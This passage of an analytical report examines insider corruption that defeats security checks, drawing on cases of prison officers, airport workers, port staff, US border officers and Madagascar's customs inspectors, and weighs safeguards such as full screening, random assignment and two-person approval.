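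A case from a federal prison in Jesup, Georgia, shows how much one employee can earn from smuggling. WSB-TV's *Former correctional officer took $80K to smuggle meth, phones into Georgia prison* (2026) reports that Ashley Brown accepted more than $80,000 to bring in methamphetamine, cannabis, the synthetic drug K2 and phones, which accomplices distributed through the prison shop. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Former BOP Correctional Officer Pleaded Guilty to Bribery and Money Laundering* (2026) puts the number of bribes at 24, all sent through a payment app between 21 May and 22 September 2022. She received an average of roughly $3,300 a bribe and $20,000 a month. Investigators started looking at Brown because of a report that prisoners were sending her money, not because of a search at the gate. In September 2026 a judge sentenced her to four years in prison.

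### Gradual entrapment

Many officers would refuse $3,000 from a stranger to smuggle in drugs, but a prisoner who sees the same officer every day can start with something much smaller, such as a personal conversation or a request to overlook a minor breach. A relationship may follow, then deliveries, with or without payment, and by then the prisoner knows enough to end the officer's career.

An officer at Five Wells, a privately run English prison, gave a prisoner her phone number, failed to report his phone and cannabis, and began a sexual relationship with him, according to Tate (2026), in *Prison officer and prisoner sentenced for misconduct in public office*. She and the prisoner also admitted smuggling offences, and a judge jailed her in January 2026, when she was 20. According to a statement in Civil Service World's *Prison officer jailed for relationship with inmate*, the prisoner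 "undoubtedly encouraged" the relationship.

The order of events is clearer at Swaleside prison in Kent. In *Devious prison officer jailed after sex with inmate and drug-smuggling plot*, Allingham (2026) reports that an officer there became engaged to a convicted robber and later plotted with him and an associate to bring in envelopes soaked in the drug spice.

At Fosse Way prison in Leicestershire, a 19-year-old officer initiated contact with a drug dealer 1,367 times in about 14 weeks. The judge told her she had been "easy prey", Vibe 107.6 reports. Older officers can be entrapped too. South West Regional Organised Crime Unit's *Former Exeter prison officer jailed* (2026) describes a 46-year-old who talked to a prisoner on his illicit phone without reporting it, and who also admitted a part in supplying drugs.

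Not every case involves a romantic relationship. Coutts (2026), in *Former prison officer and three others sentenced for smuggling contraband*, describes a male officer at Guys Marsh prison in Dorset who belonged to what police called an organised criminal enterprise. Prisons and probation services in England and Wales dismissed 405 staff for all kinds of misconduct in the year to March 2025, so a few court cases cannot show which route into corruption is most common.

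The final step, a threat of exposure, is the hardest to document. An officer who has ignored a prisoner's phone has broken the rules, and both people know it, so the prisoner may never have to state the threat, which would leave no record of it for a court to read. Ori Segal recommends that companies promise not to punish people who come forward. The same promise could help in prisons, because a prisoner would have much less leverage over an officer who could safely report a first lapse.

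Prisoners use phones to recruit staff, but the phones also preserve evidence. At Deerbolt prison in County Durham, anti-corruption officers searched a cell in June 2023 and found the phone a prisoner had used to message and video-call a prison officer. Police arrested her the next month. Other cases take far longer. North West Regional Organised Crime Unit's *Corrupt prison officer jailed for relationship with inmate and smuggling contraband* (2025) dates the first intelligence about an officer at Manchester prison to April 2016, more than nine years before a judge jailed her.

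### The escape from Clinton prison

In June 2015 two murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, with help from two employees. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian, ran the tailor shop where both prisoners worked. She had sexual encounters with Matt and wrote love notes to Sweat, who later said he replied only to placate her. Gene Palmer, a veteran officer, accepted paintings from Matt and did him favours in return.

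Mitchell supplied six hacksaw blades. WTSP (2016) reports the state inspector general's finding that officers at the front gate should have searched her bag but did not. She hid blades in frozen hamburger meat and asked Palmer to deliver it. Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break, N.Y. inspector general's report blasts* (2016) reports that Palmer did not know what was inside. But he knowingly provided pliers and a screwdriver for adjusting an electrical outlet behind Matt's cell, and he had made sure the two prisoners had adjacent cells.

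The men cut through the backs of their cells, and Sweat spent about 85 nights in the tunnels below, working on a way out. Officers should have made more than 400 bed checks over those nights, and the inspector general concluded that any one proper check would have exposed him. Officers searched cells just as carelessly. WRVO's *Report calls security lapses at Dannemora prison 'inexcusable'* (2016) reports that staff did not use the metal detectors regularly and that one officer spent his working days reading instead of inspecting cells.

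Four hundred failed checks in a row cannot plausibly be bad luck. If each check had independently had even a 1% chance of being done properly, Sweat would have had less than a 2% chance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of getting past all 400. The inspector general blamed complacency, not bribery. A habit shared by the whole night staff can therefore do as much damage as common-cause compromise, and more checks by the same people would have achieved little. According to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* (2016), the escape was the first in Clinton's 150-year history. The lack of earlier escapes probably made the checks seem pointless to the people doing them.

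Managers also knew of documented allegations about Mitchell and Sweat but left her in charge of the shop. A supervisor testified that she had no choice because of staff shortages and production pressures. The plot began in January 2015 and went undetected until the escape. Mitchell had agreed to drive the getaway car but did not turn up, so the men fled on foot. Officers killed Matt and recaptured Sweat during a three-week manhunt. Mitchell received a sentence of up to seven years and Palmer one of six months.

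New York then installed cameras and metal detectors and ordered more thorough cell inspections. Two years later, another woman working in Clinton's tailor shop was exchanging love letters with a prisoner and bringing him sweets, beef jerky and cash. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reports that an officer noticed her odd behaviour and that police arrested her after about four months. The officer's alertness mattered more in this case than the new equipment. The same round of inspections found mattresses, alarm clocks and a hammock that officers at Clinton and another prison had used to sleep on duty.

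### How a gang protected itself in Baltimore's jail

Officers in Baltimore's city jail deliberately shielded prisoners and one another, whereas Clinton's night officers were not trying to help anyone escape. By November 2013, federal prosecutors had charged 44 people, 27 of them officers, with conspiring to run the Black Guerilla Family gang in the jail and several connected buildings, according to *19 New Defendants, Including 14 Correctional Officers, Indicted For Federal Racketeering* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland. Courts convicted 40 of the 44, including 24 officers. A jury acquitted the other three officers, CBS News reports.

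Tavon White arrived in 2009 to await trial for attempted murder and led the gang there from 2011. He had sexual relationships with four officers, who all became pregnant by him and allegedly smuggled for him. Other officers worked for cash. White testified that one of them usually charged him $300 to bring in one item or $500 for three, and that he never had to force any officer to take part. He testified under a plea deal, so he had a reason to please the prosecutors, but recorded calls and 34 other guilty pleas support the outline of his story.

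The gang first needed its members to be able to move around the jail. Fenton's *Tavon White takes stand in BGF jail scandal trial* reports that the jail reserved its "working man" jobs, such as cleaning and handing out food, for well-behaved prisoners, and that these jobs let them move around the building. Prosecutors said the gang persuaded staff to give the jobs to its members. Officers brought contraband through the main entrance, and the workers could help distribute it.

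Officers also undermined the supervision that should have caught them. DEA's *13 Correctional Officers Among 25 Alleged BGF Gang Members And Associates Indicted* (2013) describes two intercepted calls in which officers warned White about upcoming searches, after which he phoned other prisoners to warn them. One officer allegedly stood guard outside a closet while another had sex with a prisoner inside. Many officers thought they would probably keep their jobs even if they were caught.

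The gang could do this without corrupting a whole shift. The jail had more than 700 employees, so even if all 27 charged officers had worked there, they would have made up less than 4% of its staff. But a surprise search works only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet. If 4% of officers are corrupt and 30 officers chosen at random know of the plan, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them could warn the prisoners. Two-person approval is harder to defeat, but it would still have been weak in Baltimore, where one prisoner had influence over four officers at once and many guards and prisoners came from the same poor neighbourhoods.

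Wendell France, a senior official who oversaw the jail, went to federal investigators in 2011 because his own attempts to crack down kept failing. He asked them not to tell him what they learned, so it would not influence his decisions. In February 2013, a few senior state prison managers confidentially arranged for 30 trusted officers from outside Baltimore to join federal agents in a surprise search of the gang's cells. This time the searchers found important evidence, and the first indictments followed in April.

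## Airport workers who bypass passenger screening

Many American airport workers are not searched on their way to work, unlike Maryland's prison officers, who had to pass a metal detector and a pat-down, even if colleagues did the search badly. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must screen every passenger and everything that goes on board a passenger aircraft. But *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration*, a federal appeals court ruling, states that workers with unescorted access to secure areas can usually enter them without physical screening (Srinivasan, 2025).

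These workers enter through staff doors, which typically have a badge reader or keypad and sometimes a fingerprint scanner. These locks check who is entering but not what they are carrying. Airports therefore rely mainly on background checks before issuing a badge, plus some random searches afterwards.

TSA estimates that more than 1.8 million people have this kind of access, according to *Airport Worker Screening* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A congressional report, *America's Airports The Threat From Within* (2017), put the number of people working at American airports at about 900,000. The larger figure includes flight crews, suppliers and government staff, which may explain the difference.

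### Guns on flights from Atlanta

In 2014 Eugene Harvey was a baggage handler for Delta Air Lines at Hartsfield-Jackson airport in Atlanta. His partner, Mark Henry, had worked for Delta until the airline fired him in 2010. Courthouse News reports that Henry allegedly flew on the free-travel privileges of his mother, a retired Delta employee.

Henry went through the TSA checkpoint carrying nothing prohibited. Harvey used his badge to bring guns in through entrances that the airport controlled. The two men arranged by text message to meet beyond the checkpoint, in a men's toilet or a food court, where Harvey handed over the guns. Henry then carried them to New York in his hand luggage, and a third man sold them.

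Harvey trafficked 135 guns in total, according to *Former baggage handler sentenced for smuggling loaded firearms onto aircraft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia. Prosecutors in Brooklyn accused the wider group of conspiring to sell 153, some of which Harvey may not have handled. They first counted at least 17 flights, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Five arrested in airline gun-smuggling case* (2014), and a later indictment listed 20, according to WSB-TV. Henry therefore carried roughly seven or eight guns a trip.

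The scheme ended because of the sales in New York, where an undercover agent bought a gun from one of the accomplices. Officers arrested Henry on 10 December 2014, the day of the last shipment, which contained 18 guns, seven of them loaded. Associated Press' *Georgia Airline Worker Arrested in Gun Smuggling Plot* reports that Henry's phone, airport video and security records then led investigators to Harvey. As in the espionage cases, the records were useful only once investigators had a suspect. Harvey later received five years in prison on New York charges and a concurrent federal sentence of 30 months.

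### Paying the screeners

Smugglers can also bribe the people who operate the checkpoint. In April 2012 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two current and two former TSA screeners with helping drug couriers at the city's main airport. The indictment described five episodes in 2011. Prosecutors said the screeners took up to $2,400 at a time to let luggage containing cocaine, methamphetamine or cannabis through the X-ray machines. Even a machine that worked perfectly could not prevent this, because a screener still had to act on the image.

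In one case, the courier went to the wrong checkpoint, where screeners who were not part of the scheme found about 5 kg of cocaine. The bribe had bought the cooperation of only certain screeners at a particular place and time. Moving screeners between checkpoints without notice would make such bribes less reliable, although a smuggler could respond by bribing more screeners.

Someone willing to smuggle drugs might also smuggle a bomb, perhaps without knowing it. In a federal sting at Dallas-Fort Worth airport between 2016 and 2018, several airline employees bypassed security to put what they thought was methamphetamine on commercial flights. *Considerations for Full Employee Screening at Airports* (Houston, Kair and colleagues, 2026) reports that one supervisor agreed to transport what he believed were plastic explosives. No terrorist group was involved, and we can't infer from one supervisor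 how many of his colleagues would have agreed.

### Daallo flight 159 and Metrojet flight 9268

On 2 February 2016 a bomb blew a hole in the side of Daallo Airlines flight 159, about 15 minutes after it left Mogadishu, Somalia. The explosion killed the bomber, Abdullahi Abdisalam Borleh. The pilots landed safely with everyone else on board, probably because the aircraft had not yet climbed high enough for cabin pressure to make the damage much worse. The Islamist group al-Shabaab claimed responsibility.

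The evidence of insider help is strong. Airport video shows two men, at least one of them an airport worker, giving Borleh what looks like a laptop after he had passed through security. Investigators believe the laptop contained the bomb. Harvey and Henry had used essentially the same method in Atlanta. In May 2016 a Somali military court gave life sentences to two men, one of them a former airport security official, and shorter terms to eight others who had worked at the airport. It is less clear how many of the eight knew what they were helping with.

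The evidence is much weaker for Metrojet flight 9268, which took off from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh on 31 October 2015 and broke up over the Sinai peninsula, killing all 224 people on board. Russia's security service concluded that a homemade bomb had destroyed the aircraft, and the Egyptian branch of Islamic State claimed the attack. Egyptian investigators initially said they had no evidence of terrorism, but Egypt's president acknowledged in February 2016 that terrorists were responsible.

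None of this establishes who put the bomb on board. In January 2016 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that investigators suspected a baggage handler, two policemen and an EgyptAir mechanic with a cousin in Islamic State. The airline and Egypt's interior ministry denied that the authorities had detained any such employees, and no public trial has tested the allegations.

An insider could also have helped without joining the plot. Airport officials told reporters after the Metrojet crash that a baggage scanner often did not work and that policemen let bags through for small bribes. If so, the bomber may only have needed to pay the same bribe as an ordinary smuggler. The bomb may also have passed through a careless inspection without an insider's help. Metrojet should therefore count only as a suspected insider case, unlike Daallo, which is documented.

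### Gaps in background checks

Many airport workers can enter without a search, so a lapse in vetting can leave an airport with very little protection against them. US auditors have found several such lapses, as well as problems with how TSA manages the risk.

TSA set up an Insider Threat Program in 2013. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020) found that the program had no up-to-date strategic plan and no performance goals, so TSA could not easily tell whether its approach was working. The previous plan covered 2014 to 2016, and TSA had neither fully carried it out nor replaced it after a senior official left. TSA published a new plan in May 2020 and later built a database to track its progress. GAO then closed both of its recommendations. The database records whether staff have reached planned milestones, which is useful for managers but does not measure whether the program reduces smuggling.

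TSA employees are insiders too. In August 2025, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, reported "friction" between TSA's investigators and its insider-threat section. Bloomberg Government's *TSA Faulted for Fumbling Coordination on Insider Threat Risks* (2025) reports that this poor coordination had weakened TSA's ability to detect threats among its staff.

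A more basic problem is that airports sometimes activate workers' badges before TSA has finished vetting them. TSA told airports in July 2026 that it was seeing this more often, according to AAAE's *Summary of TSA's July Conference Call for Airport Stakeholders* (2026), a bulletin from an association of airport executives. Some people had also dropped out of airports' records during a change of badging software, and the airports generally noticed only when those people came to renew their badges. Until then, they could keep working with gaps in their vetting.

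Four months later, Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reported that TSA had failed to enforce its rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them. Most people who receive badges before their background checks are complete would presumably pass. Leaving a badge active after a disqualifying notice is harder to excuse, because the vetting has already found a problem and nobody has acted on it.

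Even perfect vetting and searches would leave some risks. In August 2018 a ground worker took a small aircraft, which then crashed, and in July 2019 prosecutors charged a mechanic with deliberately trying to damage an aircraft. A search at the staff entrance would probably not have stopped either worker, because the access and equipment that come with the job are enough to take or damage an aircraft.

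### The cost of searching every worker

An airport could close the Atlanta loophole by searching workers as well as passengers. Security specialists call this full employee screening when it exempts only a few people, such as police officers and firefighters responding to an emergency.

In September 2020 TSA estimated that full screening of airport workers nationwide would cost $2.9–3.6 billion to set up and $2.5–3.1 billion a year to run. The running cost comes to roughly $1,400–1,700 for each of the 1.8 million workers, or about $3 for each of the 900 million passengers who flew within or to the United States in 2016. The estimate includes equipment, space, staff and the value of the time workers would spend waiting.

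GAO thought TSA had followed most good practice in estimating the cost, although it was unclear whether the total included some common items, such as programme management. GAO was more critical of TSA's conclusion that full screening was feasible. TSA had assumed an "unconstrained environment", so it ignored problems such as terminals without room for a checkpoint. It also relied mainly on the experience of the largest airports, although at small airports the same person may check in passengers, load bags and service aircraft, crossing into the secure area many times a day.

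In studies since 2008, TSA and its advisers have consistently concluded that other measures, including random searches, are cheaper and more effective than searching everyone at every entry. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, however, revised its rules in 2019 to require screening of everyone who enters a restricted area, using methods that can detect explosives. The United States formally notified the agency that it would not follow this standard, arguing that its several layers of security achieve the same result. Many other countries have required full screening for years and met little resistance, according to Houston and colleagues.

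Some American airports have voluntarily adopted full screening of workers. Of the 26 that Houston and colleagues studied, ten had full screening, including nine of the 17 largest. The sample was not representative, so these figures cannot be used to estimate the national share. Set-up costs ranged from several million dollars to more than $25 million at one major airport. Many of the airports acted after a smuggling case, at their own airport or elsewhere, and only a few had formally assessed the threat beforehand. At least six others planned to introduce full screening, often as part of a terminal expansion, when it is cheaper to make room for a checkpoint.

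Part of the disagreement depends on whether the aim is to stop smuggling or bombs. Suppose workers have a 5% chance of being searched each time they enter. A worker who smuggled guns 20 times, about the number of flights in the Atlanta case, would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never being searched, while someone who brought in a bomb once would have a 95% chance. Random searches are therefore much better at ending a long-running scheme than at preventing a single attack. The smuggler's odds would improve if he could see the searchers and turn back, or if a colleague warned him.

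### The rule in force in 2026

TSA does not require full screening of airport workers. It does some random searches of workers itself, and in October 2020 it proposed that large airports do more. Nearly all of the 170 airport operators that commented had concerns. Many thought TSA should do the searching, and their trade association objected to the cost so soon after the pandemic. TSA made few substantive changes, and the rule, known as the National Amendment, took effect in September 2023. It requires airports to search randomly chosen workers and their belongings at certain entrances, and to buy equipment that detects explosives.

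The trade association and several cities that run airports sued. In August 2025 the appeals court ruled that TSA had broken the law by consulting only airport operators and not letting the public comment, including the workers it wanted to search. The court struck down the rule but, because of the security risk, postponed the effect of its ruling until TSA adopts a replacement or decides that none is necessary, so the random searches remained compulsory.

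In October 2025, however, TSA told airports that they could pause the explosives detection requirement until further notice, according to AAAE's *TSA Suspends EDSE Requirement for Aviation Worker Screening*. AAAE had called the equipment costly and said it duplicated what TSA already had. In July 2026 TSA was still drafting the replacement rule, which it had described to the court as one of its highest regulatory priorities for the year.

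TSA's random searches can include a test for traces of explosives, but the airports' searches don't have to. A metal detector would probably have found Harvey's guns. It would be much less useful against a bomb inside a laptop, because a harmless laptop also contains metal.

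## Port and customs workers who release and clear smuggled goods

Customs officers at a large seaport can open only a small share of the containers that arrive. They pick out the ones that look risky and release the rest based on their paperwork. A smuggler may therefore only need to bribe someone who influences which containers are opened, or someone who controls where a container goes and who collects it.

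### From ship to gate

Suppose a container of bananas arrives at a European port from South America. The shipping line has already sent customs a description of the cargo, and customs officers and software have used it to decide whether to inspect the container. Cranes unload the container, and a program called the terminal operating system records where it stands. If it was selected for inspection, officers X-ray or search it. The importer's haulier then needs a release code, and the terminal hands the container to a driver who presents the right one.

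The table marks the steps at which one corrupt person could be enough, assuming that no colleague checks that person's decision.

| Step | Safeguard | Is one person's help enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Customs software and officers choose risky containers | Yes, if an officer can take a container off the list |
| Storage | The terminal system controls where each container stands | Usually not. A planner can put a container somewhere convenient, but someone else has to empty it or drive it away |
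| Inspection | Scanners and physical searches | Yes, if one officer judges the result alone |
| Release | Only the right code releases the container | Yes. Anyone who can see the code can pass it to another driver |
| Gate | The terminal checks the code | Smugglers with a genuine code may not need anyone's help here |

The release code is the weakest of these safeguards because a driver who has it can collect the container even if the importer didn't send them. A 2023 report on criminal networks in ports by Europol, the European Union's police agency, concentrated on misused container codes. The method appeals to smugglers because a single office worker can supply the code, and the smugglers' truck can then leave through the main gate with the whole container. As with John Walker's key lists, the employee copies the code and leaves the original in place, so nobody notices until the real haulier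 arrives and finds the container gone.

### Dockers, planners and forwarders in Antwerp and Rotterdam

Other methods need more people. In October 2026 Belgian prosecutors asked a court to jail a freight forwarder, Steven V., for eight years. Forwarders arrange transport for importers, which gave him what prosecutors called a privileged position in the port of Antwerp. According to Crimesite's *Antwerpse expediteur bood drugsmilieu "abonnement" van ton per maand aan* (2026), they accuse him of arranging legal cargo to hide drugs in, and of supplying "switch" containers into which corrupt dockers could move drugs that had arrived in the port. Customs presumably has less reason to inspect a switch container than one that has just come from South America.

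Intercepted messages allegedly describe a kind of subscription, under which the forwarder would always have two switch containers ready at a large terminal on quay 1742. He and a go-between would receive €100,000 a month for this availability rather than for a particular shipment. The messages do not show that anyone paid it. Prosecutors link him to seven successful shipments, involving eight men in varying combinations. Two of the men allegedly worked as his brokers, offering his services to major traffickers.

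The case began in January 2021, when a company reported a stolen container. The container turned up at its destination weighing 472 kg less than its papers stated, with two metres of empty space behind the doors. Police suspected cocaine smuggling but had little evidence until investigators cracked Sky ECC, the encrypted messaging service the smugglers used.

On 24 September 2026, customs officers found about 2,390 kg of cocaine among bananas at Quay 1742, the port's third cocaine seizure in a week, according to Transport Online's *Opnieuw grote cocaïnevangst in haven Antwerpen* (2026). A month later, police raided offices on the quay and arrested several dockers and two managers. Crimesite's *Havenmedewerkers en twee leidinggevenden opgepakt in onderzoek naar cocaïnesmokkel via Antwerpen* (2026) reports that the inquiry had already led to the seizure of more than 1.6 tonnes of cocaine in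 Belgium and abroad. Those arrested are suspects, and nobody has publicly tied them to the September seizure or to the forwarder. If the accusations against the managers are true, a rule requiring dockers to get a supervisor's approval would have done little to prevent smuggling there.

Smugglers also use middlemen who don't work in the port. In November 2026 an Antwerp court sentenced the kickboxer Jamal Ben Saddik to four years in prison and fined him €24,000. Aktualności.BE's *Kickbokser Jamal Ben Saddik skazany na cztery lata więzienia* (2026) reports that he was an intermediary in the first of six cocaine shipments and helped get 200 kg out of the port.

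In Rotterdam, police arrested three customs officers in April 2026 on suspicion of stealing information from customs computer systems, and a court released them pending trial, according to Nieuws.nl's *Drie in april aangehouden douaniers op vrije voeten* (2026). Information alone could help smugglers, who could abandon the containers they know customs has selected and collect the others. In September the harbour police arrested a 32-year-old port worker on suspicion of removing large drug consignments for several criminal organisations. He has also been released pending trial, according to Dagblad010's *Havenmedewerker aangehouden door betrokkenheid criminele organisaties* (2026). If the police are right, he could have continued to help the other organisations even after police had arrested one gang.

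One Rotterdam case suggests that pressure can replace payment. A 37-year-old terminal planner with a family and a good salary said that corrupt colleagues had "sucked" him into helping cocaine smugglers. In Drimble's *Corrupte havenplanner (37) is bang voor wraakacties* (2026), he says he has not received a single euro and fears reprisals. His account calls for some caution, because an accused man has reasons to present himself as a victim. But recruitment by colleagues is a particular problem for the two-person rule, because the second person may be the recruiter.

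### Officers who waved cars through at the US border

At a land crossing, an officer in a booth checks each driver's documents and often decides alone whether to let the car through or send it to secondary inspection, where other officers search it. A computer alert can also make the second inspection compulsory. Several officers of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have taken bribes to let smugglers through, in most cases by telling them which lane to use and when.

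Leonard George, a Customs and Border Protection officer in San Diego, told traffickers when he was on duty, which lane he had, and that they had an hour to reach it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced for Receiving Bribes*. His text messages contained a price list, from $17,000 for one vehicle to $65,000 for four. He recorded false names for drivers and left out passengers. Investigators identified about 19 crossings over six months. In October 2024, a judge sentenced him to 23 years in prison.

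Prosecutors estimated that George made between $300,000 and $400,000, according to Mexico Daily Post's *Former San Diego CBP Officer Sentenced to 23 Years for Accepting Bribes* (2024). Nineteen vehicles at $17,000 each would come to $323,000, which is within that range. But a co-defendant said that smugglers sent four or five vehicles through George's lane on every shift, which would have exceeded 19 vehicles within a week. Either the co-defendant exaggerated or investigators found only a fraction of the crossings.

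Jesse Garcia, an officer at the smaller Tecate crossing, received at least $10,000 for each vehicle he let through. He and a second officer, Diego Bonillo, used an emoji code to send traffickers their schedules and lanes, according to HSToday's *Ex-CBP Officer Sentenced for Opening His Inspection Lane to Cartel Drug Smugglers*. Garcia admitted letting in at least 477 kg of fentanyl, methamphetamine and cocaine. In August 2026 he received a nine-year sentence, which is below the ten-year statutory minimum, and FreightWaves' *Ex-CBP officer used emoji code* notes that prosecutors did not explain why. Bonillo, who worked at Otay Mesa, received 15 years. He let through at least 15 vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced for Allowing Drug-Laden Vehicles*.

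| Officer | Crossing | Known duration | Price per vehicle | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Tecate | From 2021 or earlier until he fled in March 2024 | At least $10,000 | At least 477 kg of drugs |
| George | San Diego area | Late 2021 to June 2022 | About $17,000 | About 19 crossings |
| Bonillo | Otay Mesa | October 2023 to April 2024 | Not published | At least 15 vehicles |

These prices are low for what the smugglers got in return. In February 2022 George received about $13,000 for a vehicle carrying more than 200 pounds (91 kg) of drugs, or less than $150 a kilogram.

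Changing officers' lanes without notice should make such bribes less reliable, as it would for the airport screeners in Los Angeles, but an officer with a phone can still tell smugglers which lane to use. Bonillo sent his lane assignments from a second phone that investigators did not initially know about. Garcia used the agency's flexible rules on swapping duties to get into lanes where he was not scheduled to work.

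The compulsory alerts worked better at least once. Also in February 2022, agents had placed an alert on a suspected smuggling vehicle, which forced George to send it for the second inspection, where officers found about 222 pounds of methamphetamine. George received the $13,000 for letting through the vehicle directly behind it, which belonged to the same organisation but had no alert.

The systems that were supposed to constrain Garcia and Bonillo relied on them to carry out the checks. Garcia sometimes falsely claimed that technical problems had stopped him from doing so. When the system made Bonillo refer a driver for the second inspection, he did not check that the car went there, and prosecutors allege that this was deliberate, 10News reports. A barrier that opened only after the second inspection would have been harder to get round, although it would also have trapped law-abiding drivers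 whenever the system broke down.

In at least one case, the officer made the first approach. In 2023, Celedon, an officer in Laredo, Texas, sought contacts in the Cartel del Noreste, a Mexican criminal group, so that he could sell access to his lane. The U.S. Department of Justice says he gave his schedule and directions during an undercover operation and then let the loaded vehicle through. Jimenez, a Border Patrol agent at an inland checkpoint in Arizona, also let prearranged vehicles through his lane and expected about $20,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025).

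### Random assignment at Madagascar's main port

All of these smugglers needed to reach a particular officer. If they could not know or choose who would inspect their goods, they would have to bribe nearly every officer or risk meeting an honest one. Customs agencies in much of the world use software to create this uncertainty. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2023) uses nearly four years of records to examine what happened to that software at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port.

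Customs collects nearly half of Madagascar's tax revenue, and the port of Toamasina employed about 16 inspectors, each responsible for roughly $17 million in taxes a year. Importers hire customs brokers to file their declarations, which state what the goods are and what they are worth. The main fraud is understating the value so that the importer pays less tax.

A declaration goes through five steps:

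1. The broker registers it in ASYCUDA, a customs program that more than 100 countries use.
2. An outside company, GasyNet, and a customs unit score the risk and recommend a check of the documents or a search of the cargo.
3. The software assigns the declaration to the inspector who is logged in and has the fewest pending.
4. The inspector assesses it, and can raise the declared value or report fraud.
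5. The importer or broker pays, and customs releases the goods.

In the third step, faster inspectors get more work, but the broker who filed a declaration should not affect which inspector gets it. The port manager can override the assignment and choose another inspector if, for instance, the first is ill.

#### Measuring departures from chance

Chalendard and colleagues compared two shares for every pair of inspector and broker in each half-year:

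excess share = share of the broker's declarations that the inspector handled − share of all declarations that the inspector handled

Suppose an inspector handles 6% of the port's declarations. She should get about 6% of each broker's declarations, or roughly ten of a typical broker's 173. If she gets 45 of them, or 26%, the excess share is 20 percentage points.

Some gaps will arise by chance, so the researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times, varying how fast they assumed each inspector worked. They counted an inspector and broker as a suspicious pair only if the inspector received more of the broker's declarations than in 99% of the simulations, and this held for at least 99% of the working speeds they tried. About 10% of declarations came from suspicious pairs. A second method, which also accounted for days of the week and types of goods, gave nearly the same figure.

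Declarations that nobody had a reason to manipulate provided a useful check. Suspicious pairings accounted for none of the declarations for imports on which no tax was due, and for 1% of those from trusted traders, whose goods inspectors did not examine.

About half of the declarations from suspicious pairings could have yielded more than $20,000 in tax, compared with a quarter of the others. They also tended to have higher tax rates, higher risk scores and suspiciously low declared prices. They should have received closer scrutiny, but the favoured inspectors gave them less. For every ten points of excess share, clearance was about four hours faster and the inspector was 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, which was recorded in 8% of cases on average.

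#### Who changed the assignments, and what it cost

Chalendard and colleagues think brokers paid the IT department, the port manager or both to send declarations to a chosen inspector, who then treated them leniently. The researchers never observed a bribe. The evidence points mostly to the IT department, because the software's initial assignments of inspectors were already skewed. The port manager reassigned only 6% of declarations, though his changes made the skew worse. An outside auditor found that staff were using the system's administrator account several times a day, although such an account is normally needed only a few times a year. The auditor also noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who should have had little reason to see the public.

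The administrator account was in effect a second human override, and it did more damage than the port manager's official one. Researchers could examine a record of the port manager's changes, but they had to infer the IT department's changes from statistics. Inspectors had themselves seen signs of the IT department's changes, and one complained, "I never get the good declarations."

Without the scheme, declarations from suspicious pairings would have brought in an average of $2,962 (26%) more tax each. These were about a tenth of all declarations, so the port's tax revenue would have been about 3% higher, or roughly $4.5 million a year based on the average loss per inspector. The estimate covers only this scheme and leaves out any bribes that brokers paid to inspectors the software had assigned fairly.

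In a typical half-year, one inspector accounted for about a third of the losses, and two together accounted for 55%. The tax lost through the worst inspector, $677,000 in six months, was more than 60 times an inspector's annual salary, although nobody knows how much of it the inspector received. Inspectors already earned about 21 times the country's output per person and received bonuses for detecting fraud. As at C&M Software, the employer could hardly have outbid the people offering bribes.

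The corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because the scheme brought them the most valuable declarations, which yielded a lot of tax even when the goods were undervalued. A manager who ranked inspectors by revenue might therefore have rewarded the worst offender.

Fear may also have contributed. Nearly a third of the inspectors in a national survey said importers or brokers regularly threatened them, and only 6% said unethical conduct led to punishment. Another study of Madagascar's customs, by Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), found that giving inspectors better information helped curb fraud, but corruption seemed to weaken the effect. A report confirming that a price is too low will not stop an inspector who has already agreed to ignore it.

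#### The scheme returns

After the researchers showed early results to the head of customs, he suspended the head of IT, punished several inspectors and pressed others to retire. On 18 November 2017 he also moved the assignment of declarations from his own staff to GasyNet, which used its own software. Suspicious pairings fell almost to zero. This drop is the strongest evidence that the earlier pattern was deliberate, because innocent causes, such as brokers and inspectors keeping similar hours, would not have disappeared suddenly.

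About four months later the pairings came back. GasyNet could assign a declaration only if the customs system notified it, and IT staff had found a way to switch off the notifications for short periods. Customs itself assigned the declarations that brokers registered in those periods. Over the year, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7%, bypassed the new system. Many came from uninvolved brokers who happened to file while the notifications were off, but the rest tended to go to the same inspectors as before. Suspicious pairings stayed very rare among the declarations that reached GasyNet, except for a few months when inspectors were on strike.

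The new version of the scheme was more selective. About 460 declarations, under 3% of the total, both bypassed GasyNet and went to a favoured inspector, but each cost an estimated $11,223 in tax. The port's overall loss was 2.6%, not much lower than the 3% before the reform. The loss per declaration was higher partly because the earlier count included every declaration from a suspicious pairing, including innocent ones. Chalendard and colleagues call these estimates crude. Still, tax revenue rose in the first months after the reform and then lost those gains, as one would expect if the scheme had recovered.

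GasyNet could identify the missing declarations by comparing those it had received with those that had cleared customs. This check requires no statistics or judgement about anyone's honesty, yet the manipulation was discovered only around November 2018, about eight months after it began. Better IT infrastructure eventually ended it, and assignment by an outside party became standard practice. The World Bank says any customs agency could use the researchers' method on its own administrative records. But the method would miss a port where every inspector was corrupt, because brokers there would have no reason to choose between them.

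#### A sound algorithm with a gap in front of it

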